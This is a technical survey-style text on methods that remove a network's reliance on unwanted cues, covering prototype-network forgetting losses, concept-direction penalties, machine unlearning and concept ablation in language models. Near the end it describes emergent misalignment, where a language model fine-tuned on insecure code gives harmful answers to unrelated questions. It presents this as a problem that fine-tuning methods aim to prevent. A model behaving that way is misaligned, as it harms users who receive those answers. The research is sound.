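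A hard constraint makes the optimisation difficult, so the researchers replace it with a penalty, $\lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{for}}$. Because activation falls with distance, keeping a part-prototype close to something useful has much the same effect as keeping its activation on that thing high. This leads to one loss for the forbidden patches and another for the approved ones:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{for}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\; \max_{p \in P^y,\; f \in F_y} \mathrm{act}(p, f)$$

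$$\ell_{\mathrm{rem}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\; \min_{p \in P^y,\; v \in V_y} \mathrm{act}(p, v)$$

$K$ is the number of classes, and $P^y$ contains the part-prototypes of class $y$. $F_y$ and $V_y$ contain the vectors of that class's forbidden and approved patches. The *forgetting loss* $\ell_{\mathrm{for}}$ takes the largest activation of the class's part-prototypes on its forbidden patches, then averages over classes. The *remembering loss* $\ell_{\mathrm{rem}}$ takes the smallest activation on the approved patches, with a minus sign so that training raises it. A class with no patches in the relevant set presumably adds nothing.

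Fine-tuning minimises

$$\ell + \lambda_f\,\ell_{\mathrm{for}} + \lambda_r\,\ell_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary ProtoPNet loss, made up of the cross-entropy, clustering and separation terms.

This final loss omits the distance $d$, so it does not measure how far the network has moved from its old parameters. The remembering loss preserves the response to approved patches, but Bontempelli and colleagues set its weight to zero in the bird experiments. In those experiments, only starting from the old parameters and freezing some layers could keep the network similar to the old one. The constrained problem motivates the two losses, but minimising the final loss does not solve it.

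### The maximum and the minimum

Taking the maximum keeps one strong activation from being averaged out. Suppose a class has two part-prototypes and five forbidden patches, making ten pairs. If one pair has an activation of 0.905 and the other nine have 0.018, the average is 0.107, while the maximum is 0.905. A low maximum guarantees that every pair's activation is low. The disadvantage is that only the pair with the highest activation affects each training step for that class. If both part-prototypes detect the square, training pushes one away until the other has the higher activation, then pushes that one.

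The remembering loss also takes a minimum over all pairs of part-prototypes and approved patches, so it is low only if every part-prototype of the class responds to every approved patch. Suppose a class has two part-prototypes, and the user approves a head and a wing whose vectors are a squared distance of 8 apart. With the exponential activation and $\gamma = 1$, a part-prototype exactly on the head has an activation of 0.0003 on the wing. Moving both part-prototypes to the midpoint raises the smallest activation to $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The loss is therefore lower for two part-prototypes that each respond weakly to both body parts than for one on the head and one on the wing.

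An alternative is to take the highest part-prototype activation for each approved patch, and then the smallest of these values. This would let part-prototypes specialise. The published formula causes little conflict if the approved patches for a class look alike.

Averaging over classes also weakens the penalty on each class as the number of classes grows. Bontempelli and colleagues used $\lambda_f = 100$ for tasks with five and twenty bird species. The largest activation of any one class therefore has an effective weight of $100/5 = 20$ in the smaller task and $100/20 = 5$ in the larger one. Adding classes to a network may require a higher $\lambda_f$ to penalize each cue as strongly.

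A class-specific forbidden set constrains only that class's part-prototypes. If the user forbids the blue square only for auklets, an albatross part-prototype can respond to it without raising the forgetting loss. The separation loss discourages this because it pushes albatross part-prototypes away from patches of auklet photographs, where the square appears. If no class should use a cue, putting its patch in every class's forbidden set is safer.

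### A worked example

Take a network with two classes, auklet and albatross, and use the exponential activation with $\gamma = 1$. The user has forbidden one patch, a blue square with vector $f$, for auklets only. One auklet part-prototype detects the square and lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from $f$. The other detects the head and lies at a squared distance of 4. Their activations on the forbidden patch are

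$$e^{-0.1} = 0.905 \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-4} = 0.018$$

The maximum for the auklet class is 0.905 and the albatross class adds nothing, so $\ell_{\mathrm{for}} = 0.905/2 = 0.452$. With a weight of 100, this adds 45.2 to the total loss. If fine-tuning also moves the first part-prototype to a squared distance of 4, the weighted penalty falls to 0.92.

The rise in cross-entropy is unlikely to outweigh this reduction of about 44. A network that gives both classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69, on every image, so even a network that lost all ability to tell the birds apart could keep the rise below 0.7. At this weight, forgetting the square lowers the total loss despite almost any drop in accuracy on the training images.

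### The gradient on the part-prototype

How fast the part-prototype moves depends on the gradient of its activation. With $\gamma = 1$ this is

$$\nabla_p\, e^{-\lVert p-f\rVert^2} = -2\,(p-f)\,e^{-\lVert p-f\rVert^2}$$

Training moves $p$ directly away from $f$. If $r$ is the distance between them, the gradient has length $2re^{-r^2}$. This length is largest at a squared distance of 0.5 and zero when the vectors coincide, so the forgetting loss does not move a part-prototype that exactly matches $f$, even though the loss is highest there.

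For the forgetting loss in their experiments, Bontempelli and colleagues used the logarithmic activation

$$\mathrm{act}(p,f) = \log\left(\lVert p-f\rVert^2+1\right) - \log\left(\lVert p-f\rVert^2+\epsilon\right)$$

with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The table compares the two activations, before any penalty weight.

| Squared distance | Exponential activation | Length of its gradient | Logarithmic activation | Length of its gradient |
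|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 18.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.57 | 2.40 | 5.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The logarithmic activation also has a zero gradient at an exact match. However, the gradient rises very steeply nearby and reaches a length of about 10,000 at a distance of 0.0001. (The Adam optimiser, which the researchers used, rescales gradients, so the actual steps are far smaller.)

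An exact match can arise through projection, the stage that replaces a part-prototype with a patch vector from a training photograph. If the user then forbids that patch and the same vector is stored for it, $p$ equals $f$. Other forbidden patches don't help, because the maximum selects only the exact match. For example, a second picture of the square at a squared distance of 0.1 would push the part-prototype away if the loss included it.

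The ordinary loss then has to move the part-prototype. The clustering term pulls it towards the squares in other auklet photographs, whose vectors differ slightly from $f$, and the separation term pushes it away from patches of other birds. Once it has moved even slightly, the forgetting loss pushes it further from $f$. In the example above, with half the training images showing auklets and a clustering weight of 0.5, this push has length $100r$ close to $f$, while the clustering term pulls back with only about $0.5r$, so an exact match is unstable.

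Bontempelli and colleagues switched projection off in their experiments because it drew part-prototypes closer to the cues and biased the comparison against the plain ProtoPNet. Without projection, an exact match is unlikely, and a part-prototype no longer corresponds exactly to a piece of a real photograph, so the user has to judge it from the patches it matches best.

The clustering term also affects where the part-prototype ends up. If the square has the same vector $f$ in every auklet photograph, the two forces in the example balance when

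$$100\,r\,e^{-r^2} = 0.5\,r$$

which gives an activation of 0.005 and a squared distance of 5.3. The part-prototype stays there only if nothing else in the auklet photographs matches better. The clustering term counts only the closest pair of patch and part-prototype in each image, so once some part-prototype is closer than that to a patch of the bird, the pull towards the square disappears.

Weak gradients at long range are a greater problem for the remembering loss because it acts on the pair with the lowest activation, which is the pair furthest apart. With the exponential activation, a part-prototype at a squared distance of 9 from an approved patch hardly moves towards it. The logarithmic activation gives a gradient about 90 times larger at that distance.

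### Relation to the separation loss

Bontempelli and colleagues describe the forgetting loss as a "lifted" version of the separation loss, because it runs over classes and stored patches, whereas the separation loss runs over individual training examples. Both push the closest pair apart. The forgetting loss penalises an auklet part-prototype for matching a square in an auklet photograph. The separation loss cannot do this because it compares the patches of an image only with the part-prototypes of other classes.

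They add that the two losses otherwise differ only in how fast they fall off with distance. The separation loss uses the negative squared distance, whose gradient has length $2r$, where $r$ is the distance between the vectors, and so grows as they move apart. At a squared distance of 9, its length is 6, compared with 0.0007 for the exponential activation. The forgetting loss therefore has little effect on a part-prototype that is already far from the cue, while the separation loss keeps pushing it away.

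The researchers draw the same analogy between the remembering and clustering losses, but it is weaker because the clustering loss needs only one close pair per image, while the remembering loss requires every part-prototype to be close to every approved patch.

### Relation to the IAIA-BL loss

Bontempelli and colleagues argue in their first preprint that the IAIA-BL loss also resembles a separation loss, and they repeat the derivation in the appendix of the later version. Their argument applies only to the part-prototypes of the correct class.

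In the notation used above for IAIA-BL, the mask $m$ is 1 at irrelevant pixels and $\mathrm{Up}(S_p(x))$ is the enlarged map of a part-prototype's activations. Let $u_q$ be 1 for a patch $q$ that is entirely irrelevant, 0 for one that is entirely relevant, and in between for a mixture. For one image, the derivation is

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{p\in P^y}\lVert m\odot \mathrm{Up}(S_p(x))\rVert &\le \sqrt{k}\,\max_{p \in P^y}\lVert m\odot \mathrm{Up}(S_p(x))\rVert_\infty \\ &= \sqrt{k}\,\max_{p,\,q} u_q\,\mathrm{act}(p,q) \\ &= -\sqrt{k}\,\min_{p,\,q} u_q\lVert p-q\rVert^2\end{aligned}$$

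where $k$ is the number of part-prototypes and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest entry of the map.

The constant in the first line is too small, because the norm on the left sums squares over all pixels and the constant must therefore grow with the size of the image. For example, if a network has five classes with two part-prototypes each, and both part-prototypes of the correct class have activation 1 at all 50,176 pixels of an entirely irrelevant image, each map has a norm of 224. The left side is then 448, while the right side is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Replacing $\sqrt{k}$ with the number of part-prototypes per class times the square root of the number of pixels makes the inequality correct. The second line is approximate, because it replaces an enlarged map and a pixel mask with values for whole patches. Neither problem changes which activations the loss penalises.

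A more serious problem is that the minimum in the last line is zero whenever the image has an entirely relevant patch, even if a part-prototype lies exactly on the blue square. Such a patch has the value $0 \times \lVert p-q\rVert^2 = 0$, which is the smallest value possible. With activations, the patch also has the value $0 \times \mathrm{act}(p,q) = 0$, but this does not affect the maximum because it cannot exceed the value for any other patch. The equals sign cannot hold in general either, since activations are never negative and the last expression is never positive.

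The comparison holds if the minimum covers only the irrelevant patches and the last equals sign means "penalises the same pairs":

$$-\min_{p\in P^y,\; q:\,u_q=1}\lVert p-q\rVert^2$$

This is a separation loss between a class's own part-prototypes and the irrelevant patches in its images. The forgetting loss has the same form, but uses the stored patches $F_y$ instead of the irrelevant patches and activations instead of distances.

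On this reading, the two losses differ mainly in how they treat context. IAIA-BL penalises activation anywhere outside the relevant area marked in a given image, including on cues that nobody has noticed. The forgetting loss penalises similarity only to stored patches that the user has rejected, but it does so in any image. If the bird has blue feathers, a part-prototype for its wing might lie at a squared distance of 1 from the forbidden square and have an activation of 0.37 on it. The forgetting loss would then push the part-prototype away from a useful feature, whereas IAIA-BL would not penalise it as long as it activated only inside the marked area.

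### How the network could evade the loss

The forgetting loss penalises the activation on a stored cut-out, whereas IAIA-BL penalises the activations that produce the class scores on whole images. If the network computes different vectors for the square in the cut-out and in a photograph, a part-prototype could stop responding to the cut-out but still respond to the square in the photograph.

Let $q$ be the vector for the square in a whole photograph. It can differ from $f$, the vector for the cut-out, because the convolutional layers also take in what surrounds the square. By the triangle inequality,

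$$\lVert p-q\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert p-f\rVert - \lVert f-q\rVert$$

Suppose fine-tuning has moved $p$ to a distance of 2 from $f$, so that the activation on the cut-out is 0.018. If $f$ and $q$ are 0.5 apart, then $p$ is at least 1.5 from $q$, and the activation on the square in the photograph is at most 0.105. If $f$ and $q$ are 1 apart, the activation could be as high as 0.37. If they are 2 apart, $p$ could coincide with $q$, so the inequality doesn't limit the activation at all.

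Training the convolutional layers could increase this gap. The cross-entropy and clustering terms favour keeping $q$ close to $p$, because squares still identify auklets in the training photographs, while the forgetting loss favours moving $f$ away. With only a few cut-outs in the forbidden set, the layers might learn to process cut-outs differently from photographs. The forgetting loss would then be close to zero even though the network still relied on the square.

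Bontempelli and colleagues largely prevented this by freezing the embedding layers, which had already been trained on other images. They said they did this so that training would update the part-prototypes instead. Two small adaptation layers sit between the frozen layers and the part-prototypes, and the paper does not specify whether these kept training. Each applies the same function to every patch vector separately. Training them could therefore enlarge an existing difference between the square's vectors in the cut-out and the photograph, but could not create one if the frozen layers gave the square the same vector in both.

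It also matters when the program converts the cut-outs into vectors. The published code from Bontempelli and colleagues stores them as images, so the program has to convert them during or just before fine-tuning. If it converts them only once and the adaptation layers keep training, $p$ and $q$ can drift together away from the stored $f$. The activation on $f$ could fall to 0.018 while the activation on squares in photographs stays at 0.905. Converting the cut-outs again at every step prevents this drift, because $f$ moves whenever the layers change. If all the layers before the part-prototypes are frozen, the two procedures give the same result.

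A part-prototype could also detect the square from a neighbouring patch, whose vector contains some information about the square but may be far from $f$. The next debugging round could reveal this, because the program would highlight the area beside the square. If that area lay on the bird, though, the user would probably approve it.

The class weights can also counteract the loss, because it limits activations but not the weights applied to them. In the worked example, the activation on the square fell from 0.905 to 0.018, so a class weight about 49 times larger would restore its original contribution to the score. With the logarithmic activation, the same change in distance lowers the activation from 2.40 to 0.22, so a weight 11 times larger would be enough. The last stage of ProtoPNet training refits the class weights on images in which the square still predicts the label. This stage could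 use the remaining activation if it still differed clearly between photographs with and without squares.

In the experiment with coloured squares, the corrected network of Bontempelli and colleagues performed as well on test photographs without squares as a network trained without them, so it had learned to recognise the birds. The experiment did not test whether adding a square to a photograph of an albatross would still cause the network to misclassify it. A direct test would add squares to whole photographs and measure the part-prototypes' activations and the network's output.

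Even if the network passed that test, it would have forgotten the square only in the weaker sense, because the frozen layers produce the same activations as before fine-tuning. Bontempelli and colleagues present the forgetting loss as a way to stop a network from relearning the same cue, but it works only while it is part of training. Anyone who later fine-tunes the network on photographs with squares needs to keep the forbidden set and the penalty.

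## Forgetting a concept given as a set of examples

Most networks have no part-prototypes for a person to inspect, and some cues, such as the brightness of an overexposed X-ray, cover the whole image and so can't be cut out or masked. A person can still define the concept by sorting images into those that have it and those that don't. Some methods use these examples to find a direction inside the network and penalise the network for responding to it. Others directly raise the network's loss on chosen examples.

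### Two ways to compute a concept direction

Suppose we split a network at an internal layer. Let $a(x)$ be the vector of activations at that layer for image $x$, and let the *head* $\tilde f$ be the rest of the network, which turns activations into class scores. A *concept direction* $h$, often called a "concept activation vector" in papers, is a vector that points from the activations of images without the concept to those of images with it.

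The usual method is to fit a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, that tells the two groups of activations apart. The concept direction is then the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using the correlation between activations and concept labels instead:

$$h = \sum_{x,t}\left(a(x) - \bar a\right)\left(t - \bar t\right)$$

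Here $t$ is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, and the bars denote averages. Because $t$ has only two values, this *signal direction* is proportional to the mean activation on images with the concept minus the mean activation on images without it.

A linear classifier and the difference of means can give different directions for a concept because the classifier uses anything that helps to separate images with the concept from images without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a blue square adds $(1, 0)$ to their activations. The amount of sky in the photograph, which is unrelated to the square, adds a random multiple of $(0.8, 0.6)$. The activations of the two groups of images then lie on two parallel lines. With enough images, a support vector machine places its boundary halfway between the lines, and the vector perpendicular to the boundary is $(0.6, -0.8)$. The sky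 has no effect along this vector, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, so the groups separate perfectly. But the vector's cosine with the square's true direction is only 0.6, where 1 would mean that the two point the same way. The difference of means is close to $(1, 0)$ because the sky adds about the same amount to both means.

Pahde and colleagues prove that correlated noise of this kind makes logistic regression and support vector machines favour a direction other than the true one. They also show that the classifier's direction depends on the scale of each neuron. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 multiplies that neuron's entry in the signal direction by 1,000, but divides its entry in the direction from an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000. Rescaling the neurons before fitting the classifier helped in their experiments, though the signal direction was still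 closer to the true one.

The signal direction is a difference of means, so it averages out only features that are unrelated to the concept. If every auklet photograph has a square and no other photograph does, the difference also contains everything that distinguishes auklets from other birds. Suppose the square adds $(1,0)$ and the auklet adds $(0,1)$. The difference is then $(1,1)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the square's direction. Penalising it would also discourage the network from recognising the bird. Comparing auklets with and without squares avoids this, but someone may have to edit photographs to get both kinds.

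Edited pairs are easier to make for text. *SWEET* (2026) estimates directions in language models by comparing the activations for original problems and altered versions. It divides the mean change in each dimension by a term that grows with how much that change varies between pairs. This reduces the influence of dimensions where the change is inconsistent, but the resulting direction no longer matches that of the average change.

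### How well the directions match the cue

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) inserted cues into images to measure how each cue changed the activations. They brightened hand X-rays, put timestamps on ImageNet photographs, and hid a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images, where people can hardly see it. For each dataset, they compared the estimated directions with the average measured change in the activations of VGG-16, a convolutional network.

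The cosine was over 0.9 for the signal direction and under 0.6 for the directions from support vector machines and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression. Two other architectures gave similar results.

This comparison somewhat favours the signal direction, since both it and the measured change are differences between average activations. But the measured change is the right target, because a network relies on a cue if adding the cue changes its output. Every method had lower cosines with the change in individual images, although the signal direction's were often twice as high as the others'. A cue's effect varies between images. For example, a black timestamp on a dark background hardly changes the activations. A single direction therefore describes a cue's average effect better than its effect on any one image.

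The usual checks do not reveal a poor direction. Pahde and colleagues found that the classifier directions detected the cue in images better than the signal direction did, even though they matched the cue's effect less well. Dreyer and colleagues mapped where in an image each direction responded. On the three collections with inserted cues, the maps looked equally convincing for all directions.

### The RR-ClArC loss

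Dreyer and colleagues use the concept direction in a loss called RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation:

$$L_{\mathrm{RR}}(x) = \left(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\right)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_a \tilde f$ describes how the output changes with each activation. Its product with $h$ is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along the concept direction. The loss squares this rate, so increases and decreases count equally.

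RR-ClArC is an attribution penalty because the gradient is an attribution map over internal neurons, with $h$ in place of the mask. The loss of Ross and colleagues squares the gradient at each masked pixel separately, whereas RR-ClArC sums the contributions of all neurons before squaring, so it measures the effect of moving the neurons together, as the cue moves them. RR-ClArC is also a forgetting loss because it grows when the network still responds to a concept that a person has forbidden. The person defines the concept once, through examples, and the same $h$ applies to every image. The two families differ in what the person supplies, and the same formula can belong to both.

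This matters for cues without a location, such as brightness. A mask for brightness has to cover the whole X-ray, including the bones, so the pixel-based penalty discourages the network from using any part of the image. With a direction for brightness, the network can still respond to the bones, provided that they affect the activations differently from brightness.

With several classes, the loss needs a single number to differentiate. Dreyer and colleagues multiply the class scores by a vector $m$ and add them up:

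$$L_{\mathrm{RR}}(x) = \left(\nabla_a\left[m \cdot \tilde f(a(x))\right] \cdot h\right)^2$$

Setting every entry of $m$ to 1 can hide the network's reliance on the concept. If moving along $h$ raises the auklet score at a rate of 4 and lowers the albatross score at the same rate, the sum of the scores doesn't change, so the loss is zero. Dreyer and colleagues found that randomly setting each entry to 1 or −1 for each image worked better. In the example, the loss is then 0 or 64 with equal probability, and its average of 32 is the sum of the two squared rates. Setting $m$ to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest limits the forgetting to that class.

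Fine-tuning has to freeze every layer up to the one where $h$ was computed, since otherwise the direction could stop representing the cue. As in ProtoPDebug, the frozen layers still respond to the cue, so the network forgets it only in the weaker sense. Freezing also reduces the compute the loss needs, because its gradient passes only through the head. The loss added about 20% to the training time of VGG-16, compared with 73% for the pixel-based penalty.

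RR-ClArC has the same flat-gradient problem as the input-gradient penalty when the head is curved, because both measure only the effect of a very small change.

### Zero penalty with the wrong direction

A linear head has no curvature, so it isolates the effect of an inaccurate direction. Let the score for "auklet" be $w \cdot a$, where $w$ has one weight for each of the two neurons in the earlier example. The square adds $(1,0)$ to the activations, so it adds the first weight to the score. The table compares the penalty for the classifier's direction, $(0.6, -0.8)$, with the penalty for the true direction.

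| Weights of the head | Effect of adding the square | Penalty with the classifier's direction | Penalty with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 5.76 | 16 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 5.76 | 0 |

Training can eliminate the penalty on a head with weights $(4, 0)$ by raising the second weight to 3, without reducing the head's reliance on the square. A head with weights $(0, 3)$ does not rely on the square but still has a penalty of 5.76, so training would discourage a response unrelated to the cue.

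Training on the penalty alone would remove only part of the reliance. Starting from $(4, 0)$, gradient descent moves the weights along $h$ to $(2.56, 1.92)$, where the penalty is zero but the square still adds 2.56 to the score. A head that starts out aligned with the cue keeps a fraction $1 - \cos^2$ of its reliance, where $\cos$ is the cosine between $h$ and the cue's direction. It keeps 64% for a cosine of 0.6 and 19% for a cosine of 0.9. The ordinary loss can then raise the reliance again while the penalty stays at zero. In this example, that would also make the score depend more on the sky, which the ordinary loss discourages, but a layer with hundreds of neurons has many more ways to use the cue at zero penalty.

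Pahde and colleagues' experiments with RR-ClArC are consistent with this, at least for one architecture. They measured the share of an attribution map that fell on a timestamp in skin-lesion images. For VGG-16, the share was 0.62 before correction, between 0.54 and 0.60 after correction with the four classifier directions, and 0.26 with the signal direction. For ResNet-18, it was between 0.28 and 0.30 in every case, although accuracy on images with the timestamp improved most with the signal direction. Corrections near the output worked better on VGG-16, but Dreyer and colleagues regard the best choice of layer as an open question.

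### Adding the direction or projecting it out

Two earlier methods in the ClArC family change the activations instead of penalising the gradient:

$$a'(x) = a(x) + \gamma(x)\,h$$

If $h$ has length 1, then $\gamma(x) = \mu - h \cdot a(x)$, which gives every image the same value $\mu$ along the concept direction. P-ClArC, the projective version, sets $\mu$ to the average value for images without the cue and applies this change when the network is in use, so it needs no fine-tuning. A-ClArC, the augmentive version, sets $\mu$ to the average value for images with the cue and applies the change during fine-tuning.

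For a linear head, P-ClArC has the same effect as moving the weights along $h$ until the RR-ClArC penalty is zero. When P-ClArC uses the classifier's direction, the square still changes the activations by $(0.64, 0.48)$ and adds 2.56 to the score of a head with weights $(4, 0)$. An inaccurate direction therefore causes the same problem in both methods.

A-ClArC can fail even with the exact direction. Suppose the activation along $h$ is 1 with the square and 0 without it, and the head gives it a weight of 4. During fine-tuning, A-ClArC sets this activation to 1 for every image, which adds 4 to every score. Training can cancel this by lowering the head's constant term by 4 and leaving the weight unchanged. After fine-tuning, when the activations are no longer altered, a photograph with a square again scores 4 higher than the same photograph without one. This may help explain why Dreyer and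 colleagues found that methods that change the activations mostly reduced sensitivity to the cue only slightly, even when accuracy improved. In their experiments, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the cue.

Neither A-ClArC nor P-ClArC can target a single class, because both change the activations before the head computes any class scores. They remove the timestamp for "digital clock" as well as for "tench", a fish whose training photographs had timestamps.

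### What a forget set specifies

Machine unlearning uses examples without computing a direction. The *forget set* $D_f$ contains the training examples whose influence the method should remove, and the *retain set* $D_r$ contains the others. A common method is *gradient ascent*, which raises the loss on the forget set. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, use a version that also lowers the loss on the retain set:

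$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left(L(D_f;\theta_t) - \alpha\, L(D_r;\theta_t)\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the network's parameters after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain set (1 in their experiments).

No term in this formula refers to a cue. If the forget set contains all the auklet photographs and every one has a square, the network can raise its loss by ignoring the square or by no longer recognising auklets. The retain set contains neither squares nor auklets, so it does not favour either outcome.

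Putting auklets without squares in the retain set helps, but gradient ascent can then go too far. Suppose the auklet score is $4c + 2b$, where $c$ is 1 if there is a square and $b$ is 1 if the bird is an auklet. Reducing the square's weight from 4 to 0 would give both kinds of auklet photograph a score of 2, which is the desired result. But reducing it to −4 would raise the loss on the forget set even more, since auklets with squares would score −2, while those without would still score 2. The network would then rely on the square as evidence against auklets.

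Aylapuram and colleagues tested five methods on three image collections. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, they put a red patch on half the training images of birds and used these as the forget set. Retraining from scratch without them reduced accuracy on the forget set from 99.8% to 14.1%, which they count as successful forgetting. But a network that had learned to recognise birds from the other half should recognise most birds with patches. Test accuracy also fell from 85.5% to 75.7%, about as much as if the network had stopped recognising birds, so it seems to have lost the class as well as the patch.

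In the bird-species experiment, the forget set contained photographs taken from far away, because distance was correlated with certain species. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on these photographs from 80.7% to 37.0%, and test accuracy from 78.7% to 64.4%. But a network that had stopped relying on distance should still be able to identify distant birds, so the drop in accuracy on these photographs is not evidence that the trained network stopped using distance as a cue.

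In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the network had to detect smiles, and far more of the smiling faces were women's than men's. Gradient ascent reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of "smiling" predictions by 97%, but it also reduced test accuracy from 94.2% to 50.9%, close to guessing. A network that gave everyone the same answer would have no gap, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of selective forgetting. The paper's combined score still ranked gradient ascent first on CelebA.

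### When networks drop the cue instead of the class

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, studied the opposite problem, in which the user wants the network to forget a class that goes with a cue. They used Waterbirds, which pairs kinds of bird with backgrounds, BAR, which pairs actions with places, and a biased version of NICO++, which pairs objects with surroundings. The usual pairing appeared in 99.5% of training images and half of test images.

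The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each collection and then used all training images of one class as the forget set. Under gradient ascent, images with an unusual background were easier to forget than those with the usual one. But the loss on the unusual images later fell sharply, and the network became more accurate on them than it had been before unlearning. A linear classifier trained to identify the background from the network's activations also did worse after unlearning. The researchers concluded that the network had mainly forgotten the background rather than the class, and called this "shortcut unlearning".

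The table gives the percentage of test images from the forgotten class that each network still classified correctly. A network retrained without the class scored zero on all three collections.

| Unlearning method | Waterbirds | BAR | Biased NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Fine-tuning on random labels | 9.3 | 36.4 | 25.6 |
| Imitating an untrained or incompetent network | 56.0 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
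| CUPID | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

CUPID, Kwon and colleagues' own method, first moves the parameters slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on each image. It takes the 5% of images whose loss rises most as a rough sample of those that the network classifies without the cue. It then uses these images to find the parameters that matter most for recognising the class itself, and updates those parameters and the rest separately. On the training images, CUPID reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to between 6.9% and 7.7%, compared with 22.3% to 58.6% for gradient ascent.

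The accuracies also suggest that gradient ascent only partly removed the network's reliance on the cue. On the Waterbirds training images, accuracy on the forgotten class was 35.0% overall and 36.4% for the background group with the higher accuracy, 29.2 points above the other group. The higher figure must belong to the group with the usual background, since 99.5% of these images had it. A network that had stopped using the background should do about equally well on both groups. The conclusion that the network dropped the cue instead of the class is therefore too strong if it means that the network no longer relied on the cue at all.

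### Pairs that differ only in the cue

A pair of images that differ only in the cue identifies more clearly what to forget. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses such pairs to measure and remove a network's reliance on the cue. It measures reliance as the average change in the predicted probability when only the cue changes.

The method builds on influence functions, which Shao and colleagues also used in their penalty. One version ranks the training examples by how much they contribute to the reliance and removes the effect of the most harmful ones. Another works without the training data, using a small outside set of pairs:

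$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta + \sum_i H^{-1}\left(\nabla_\theta L(c_i) - \nabla_\theta L(\bar c_i)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is an example with the cue, $\bar c_i$ is its counterpart with the cue changed, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The first gradient term raises the loss on $c_i$, as in gradient ascent. The second lowers the loss on $\bar c_i$, which has the same label.

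Suppose a logistic model gives the square a weight of 4 and the bird's own features a weight of 0. The model assigns a probability of 0.98 to an auklet with a square and 0.5 to the same auklet without one. If $H$ is the sum of the second derivatives for these two images, the update reduces the square's weight to about 1 and raises the weight on the bird's features to 2. If $H$ is their average, as in the paper's definition, the step is twice as long and the square's weight becomes about −2. Both updates move the weights in the right direction, but the step length needs to be checked on other pairs.

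Chen and colleagues derive the influence estimates by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, which isn't true for a deep network. Their method updates only a small part of the network, such as its top layers. A single linear layer on fixed activations comes closer to meeting the assumption. On coloured digits, faces and income data, they report accuracy similar to or better than that of other methods, with less bias and less computation.

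This method needs pairs of images that differ only in the concept, and these can be hard to make. Aylapuram and colleagues left it out of their CelebA experiment because it is difficult to change a person's apparent gender without changing anything else. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they covered the red patches and fine-tuned the network on the altered images, which made the measured gap between groups 35% worse than in the original network. They suggest that the absence of a patch had become a new cue. This is not a direct test of the paired update, because they used only the altered images, whereas Chen and colleagues subtract the gradient for one image from the gradient for its counterpart.

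### Concept ablation in language models

In language models, similar methods often aim to prevent fine-tuning from creating reliance on a concept. One example is *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes how this method works.

1. The user fine-tunes the model and compares its internal activations before and after.
2. The user finds the main directions of change, interprets them and selects those that represent the unwanted concept.
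3. The user fine-tunes the original model again while removing these directions from its activations.

At each selected layer, the removal step replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a - QQ^{\top}a$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted directions. This is a projection like that of P-ClArC, except that it takes place during training and can cover several directions at once. The training examples can no longer reward the model for using those directions.

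*Inoculation Adapters* compares this method with *preventative steering*, which adds a fixed vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, much as A-ClArC adds a cue. This is presumably meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the model's weights, since the added vector already supplies it.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) objects that removing a concept from the activations can also remove information that the model needs. Its main example is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper attributes this to the persona of a malicious programmer, which all the examples share and the model learns together with the coding task. Earlier work supports this explanation, since fine-tuning on the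 same code presented as teaching material did not produce the harmful answers.

Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each weight matrix that fine-tuning changes, it then finds the strongest single pattern in the change, $uv^{\top}$. The vector $v$ specifies which input activations the pattern responds to, and $u$ specifies what it adds to the output. GRASP discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again from the original model, removing this pattern from each gradient $g$:

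$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

The brackets $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ denote the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices. The model keeps any use of the pattern it learned before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning no longer pushes the weights further in the pattern's direction.

Nobody has to name the concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern matches the unwanted one if the task is varied and the unwanted pattern is consistent across examples and produces much larger gradients than the task does. If any of these conditions fails, the proof doesn't apply, but the procedure still removes whichever pattern is strongest. That pattern could be part of the task, so a person should inspect it before it is removed.

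Even a fairly good match would remove only part of the effect. If $u$ and $v$ each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true vectors, about a third of each gradient's component along the true pattern remains.

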